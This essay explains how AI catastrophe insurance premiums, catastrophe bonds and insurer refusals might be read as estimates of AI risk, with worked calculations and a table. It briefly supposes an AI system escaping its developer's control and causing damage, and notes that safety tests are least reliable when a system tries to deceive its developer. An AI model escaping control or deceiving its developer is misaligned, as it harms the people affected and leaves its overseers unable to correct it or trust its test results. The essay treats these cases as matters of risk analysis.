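Suppose a developer pays $100 million a year for $2 billion of catastrophe cover, and the insurer's expenses take $20 million of that. If the remaining $80 million is four times the expected loss, the expected loss is $20 million, and the implied chance of a full claim is 1% a year.

That is the chance of a paid claim, which is lower than the chance of a catastrophe if some catastrophes lead to no payment. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2% if half of catastrophes would lead to a paid claim, and 10% if only a tenth would.

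Reasonable people could disagree by that much. One analyst might think that the policy covers 90% of possible catastrophes, that courts would hold the developer liable for 70% of those, and that the insurer could pay 80% of the resulting claims. About half of all catastrophes would lead to a payment. Another might put the same figures at 60%, 25% and 67%, in which case only about a tenth would.

The table also varies the loading.

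| Premium after expenses, as a multiple of expected loss | Every catastrophe leads to a paid claim | Half do | A tenth do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 20% |
| 4 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |

The same $100 million premium therefore fits yearly chances from 0.5% to 20%, a factor of 40.

The table assumes that only catastrophes lead to full claims, but a $2 billion claim could also follow from a much smaller event, such as a cyberattack that closed a few hospital chains for several weeks. A fuller version of the calculation is:

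Chance of a catastrophe = chance of a paid claim × share of paid claims that come from catastrophes ÷ share of catastrophes that lead to a paid claim

If a catastrophe means at least $100 billion in damage, perhaps only one full claim in ten would come from one. If the chance of a full claim is 1% and half of catastrophes lead to one, the chance of a catastrophe is then 0.2%, compared with 2% if every full claim came from a catastrophe.

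The premium also covers only one developer. If five developers each had a 1% chance of a claim in a year and their accidents were independent, the chance of at least one claim would be 4.9%. If the same cause would lead to claims against all five, that chance would be close to 1%. Uninsured developers would add to the risk without affecting any premium.

### Why nobody can price extinction

Some experts warn that humans could lose control of advanced AI systems, which could lead to human extinction. No premium can include the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay it.

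If an insurer were certain that AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone in the next year and no chance of causing a smaller disaster, it would expect to pay nothing on a $2 billion policy, because nobody would be left to make a claim. It could sell the policy for little more than its administrative costs and still make a profit in any year without an extinction. An investor in catastrophe bonds would be in the same position. Someone who expected extinction might prefer to spend money now rather than lend it, but that would affect ordinary government bonds too.

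Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but they think insuring related risks may help control that risk. For example, if an AI system escaped its developer's control and did $5 billion in damage before someone stopped it, an insurer would have good reason to prevent a repeat. The price of insurance against such escapes would be some evidence about the risk of losing control. But estimating the chance of extinction from that price would require knowing how often escapes end in extinction rather than an insurable loss, and insurers have no special knowledge of that.

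Courts could bring some of the uninsurable risk into premiums through punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victims. Trout and colleagues note that Weil wants courts to use them for near misses. Suppose an AI accident causes $100 million in damage, and a court decides that the accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The court could add $1 billion in punitive damages, the expected cost of the disaster that didn't happen. If the developer's policy covered punitive damages, its premium would rise. But the increase would reflect the insurer's forecast of court decisions, so it would not be an independent estimate of the danger.

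### The lessons of cyber insurance

The main critics of relying on insurers are Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they recall that in 2012 American officials hoped insurers would discover which security measures worked and reward companies for adopting them. Insurers mostly ended up basing premiums on a company's revenue and industry. They asked customers to fill in long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully report using encryption that it had set up badly.

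Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, because assessing a model's safety is even harder than assessing a computer network's security. Their main concern is that developers would have little reason to invest in safety if it didn't lower their premiums. Such premiums would also be poor evidence of risk, because two developers with the same revenue might pay the same price even if one had much better safeguards.

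They also describe how cyber insurers failed to learn from their own claims. After an attack, the lawyers that insurers supplied sometimes kept investigators' findings out of the record because plaintiffs could have used them in court. Insurers therefore didn't always know which safeguards a victim had used. The ransomware surge caught insurers unprepared, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

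Trout replies that crude prices can still do some good. Cyber insurance is usually profitable even though insurers rely on rough measures such as company size. An AI developer whose premium rose with its sales would pay more as it released its models more widely, so it would have some reason to hold back. This argument supports using insurance to influence developers more than using it to estimate risk, because a premium that is ten times too high or too low can still rise with sales but gives the wrong probability.

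Trout and colleagues argue that some cyber insurers are better than others at judging risk. Among the 20 largest American groups, the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 to 74 percentage points in 2020, during the ransomware surge. They attribute this partly to careful underwriting. But sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap even if luck explains all of it, and a few very large claims could widen it in a bad year. Some specialists known for monitoring their customers closely also report low loss ratios, which is more persuasive evidence.

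### Is a rough price better than nothing?

Insurers' estimates only have to be better than the alternatives to be useful. Trout notes that a government agency would also struggle to assess AI risk, since most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. The agency would have no more past disasters to study than insurers do, and less money at stake.

A rough price can also cast doubt on some extreme claims. Suppose the developer in the worked example says that its models have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Even if the insurer charges ten times the expected loss, as actuaries did for some ambiguous risks in experiments, the $100 million premium implies a 0.4% chance of a full claim, 400 times the developer's figure. The developer would need to explain the gap, although the insurer could be wrong or smaller accidents could account for most of the premium.

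A low early premium would be much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk than a high one. An insurer might charge little because it thought the models were safe, because it expected to win in court, or because it had missed something. The pricing errors that cost insurers most in the past were premiums set too low.

Governments could also collect insurers' estimates without waiting for a market. Carpenter and colleagues want an AI version of the US Treasury's annual terrorism exercise, which is compulsory for all but the smallest insurers. At least 90% respond, and the whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues argue that much of the damage from an AI catastrophe would resemble things insurers already estimate, such as disease or the failure of a cloud provider, though critics could object that the catastrophe might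 spread in ways a single scenario can't capture.

As with terrorism, these estimates would cover the size of a loss but not its probability, and insurers would lose nothing by answering carelessly.

### Comparing developers

Prices may be more useful for comparing developers than for measuring absolute risk. Suppose one insurer sells identical $2 billion policies to two developers and charges the first $100 million and the second $150 million. If the loading and the share of catastrophes that lead to claims are the same for both, the second is 1.5 times as likely to have a claim. The implied chances might be 1% and 1.5%, or 4% and 6%, but the ratio is the same.

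Nuclear insurers' ratings of individual reactors offer some precedent for this.

Reti and Weil's proposal relies on such comparisons. They want an independent index of each developer's safety practices to partly determine its coupon, so that safer companies pay less. This could reward good practices, but it would make the coupons less informative. If the index's formula added two percentage points to a developer's coupon, that difference would reflect only the judgment of the index's designers. Investors' own opinions would appear in the prices at which they later traded the bonds.

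Comparing developers' premiums can also mislead when their loadings differ. A secretive developer might pay more because its insurer was unsure about its models, while a more open competitor with a higher accident risk paid less. Charging for secrecy may be good policy, since it encourages disclosure, but the higher premium wouldn't prove that the secretive developer was more dangerous. And if premiums depend mostly on revenue, as Schwarcz and Wolff expect, the comparison would mainly show which company had more revenue.

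A developer's premium can rise from one year to the next even if the danger has not grown, because investors may be charging more for every kind of disaster. Catastrophe bond yields, for example, rose together while expected losses hardly changed. A rise in AI premiums would be better evidence of growing danger if hurricane premiums stayed flat.

### Can tests replace claims?

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers make up for the lack of past claims by running an AI system through realistic tasks to see how often it fails, and by having experts attack it to see how much damage it could do. The failure rate would help insurers estimate the probability of a loss, and the potential damage would help them estimate its maximum size. Trout adds that AI is easier to study than nuclear power was, because nobody could cheaply stress-test a working reactor.

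Pricing from test results should work well for common failures. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account in 20 of 10,000 test runs, the insurer can estimate a failure rate of about 0.2% and combine it with the average payment to estimate expected losses. Two systems built on the same model can have very different failure rates, which an industry-wide average would hide.

Rare failures are much harder to measure. If a system completes 3,000 tests without a dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10 million real tasks would produce about 10,000 dangerous errors. More tests would narrow the range, but only for situations the testers had thought of. Tests are also least reliable when a system is trying to deceive its developer, which is one of the cases people most want insurers to assess.

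Governments may have better information on some of these dangers. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from classified tests of whether models could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Insurers could then set prices using results that no private tester could produce. But if every insurer used the same scores, their prices would no longer be independent of one another or of the government's judgement.

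Tests also leave out accumulation risk, because they examine one system at a time. An insurer could know exactly how often a model failed in a hospital and still not know whether thousands of its policyholders would have the same failure on the same day.

### What does a refusal to insure mean?

Insurers' reluctance to cover AI does not necessarily mean that they have calculated the risk and found it too high. Reti and Weil make a cautious version of that inference about their bonds. They write that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

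But insurers also refuse risks for other reasons. If Trout's expectations are right, an insurer might cover a developer for $200 million but not for $1 billion. The chance of an accident would be the same, but the larger policy could threaten the insurer's survival. Insurers may also refuse a risk because they suspect they are missing an important fact. The reinsurers interviewed after the pricing experiments said they would refuse for this reason.

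Insurers' past refusals to cover a risk have been a poor guide to later losses. Before the year 2000, insurers widely excluded damage from the Y2K date bug, which turned out to do little harm. They had also pressed customers to fix their software, so the exclusions may have helped prevent the losses they excluded. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, insurers were nervous about cyber cover in the 2010s because they couldn't assess the risk. They later built a profitable business in it.

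A refusal shows that the insurer has noticed the risk, unlike property insurers when they covered malware for free. It also shows that the insurer doesn't consider the risk negligible, or at least can't persuade itself or its reinsurers that it is. The broad AI exclusions in ordinary policies are weaker evidence, because an insurer can add one without studying the risk.

There may also be no market because developers don't want to buy cover. A developer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe anyway has little reason to pay $100 million a year to protect the people it might harm. If it doesn't buy the cover, outsiders learn nothing about what an insurer would have charged.

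A refusal would be more informative if the insurer disclosed the offer it had turned down. Suppose a developer offered $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover, and an insurer with enough capital refused. If expenses would take 20% of the premium and the insurer normally accepts a remainder of four times the expected loss, it must think the yearly chance of a full claim is above 2%. A refusal can't be turned into a probability without knowing the offer, the multiple and whether the insurer had enough capital.
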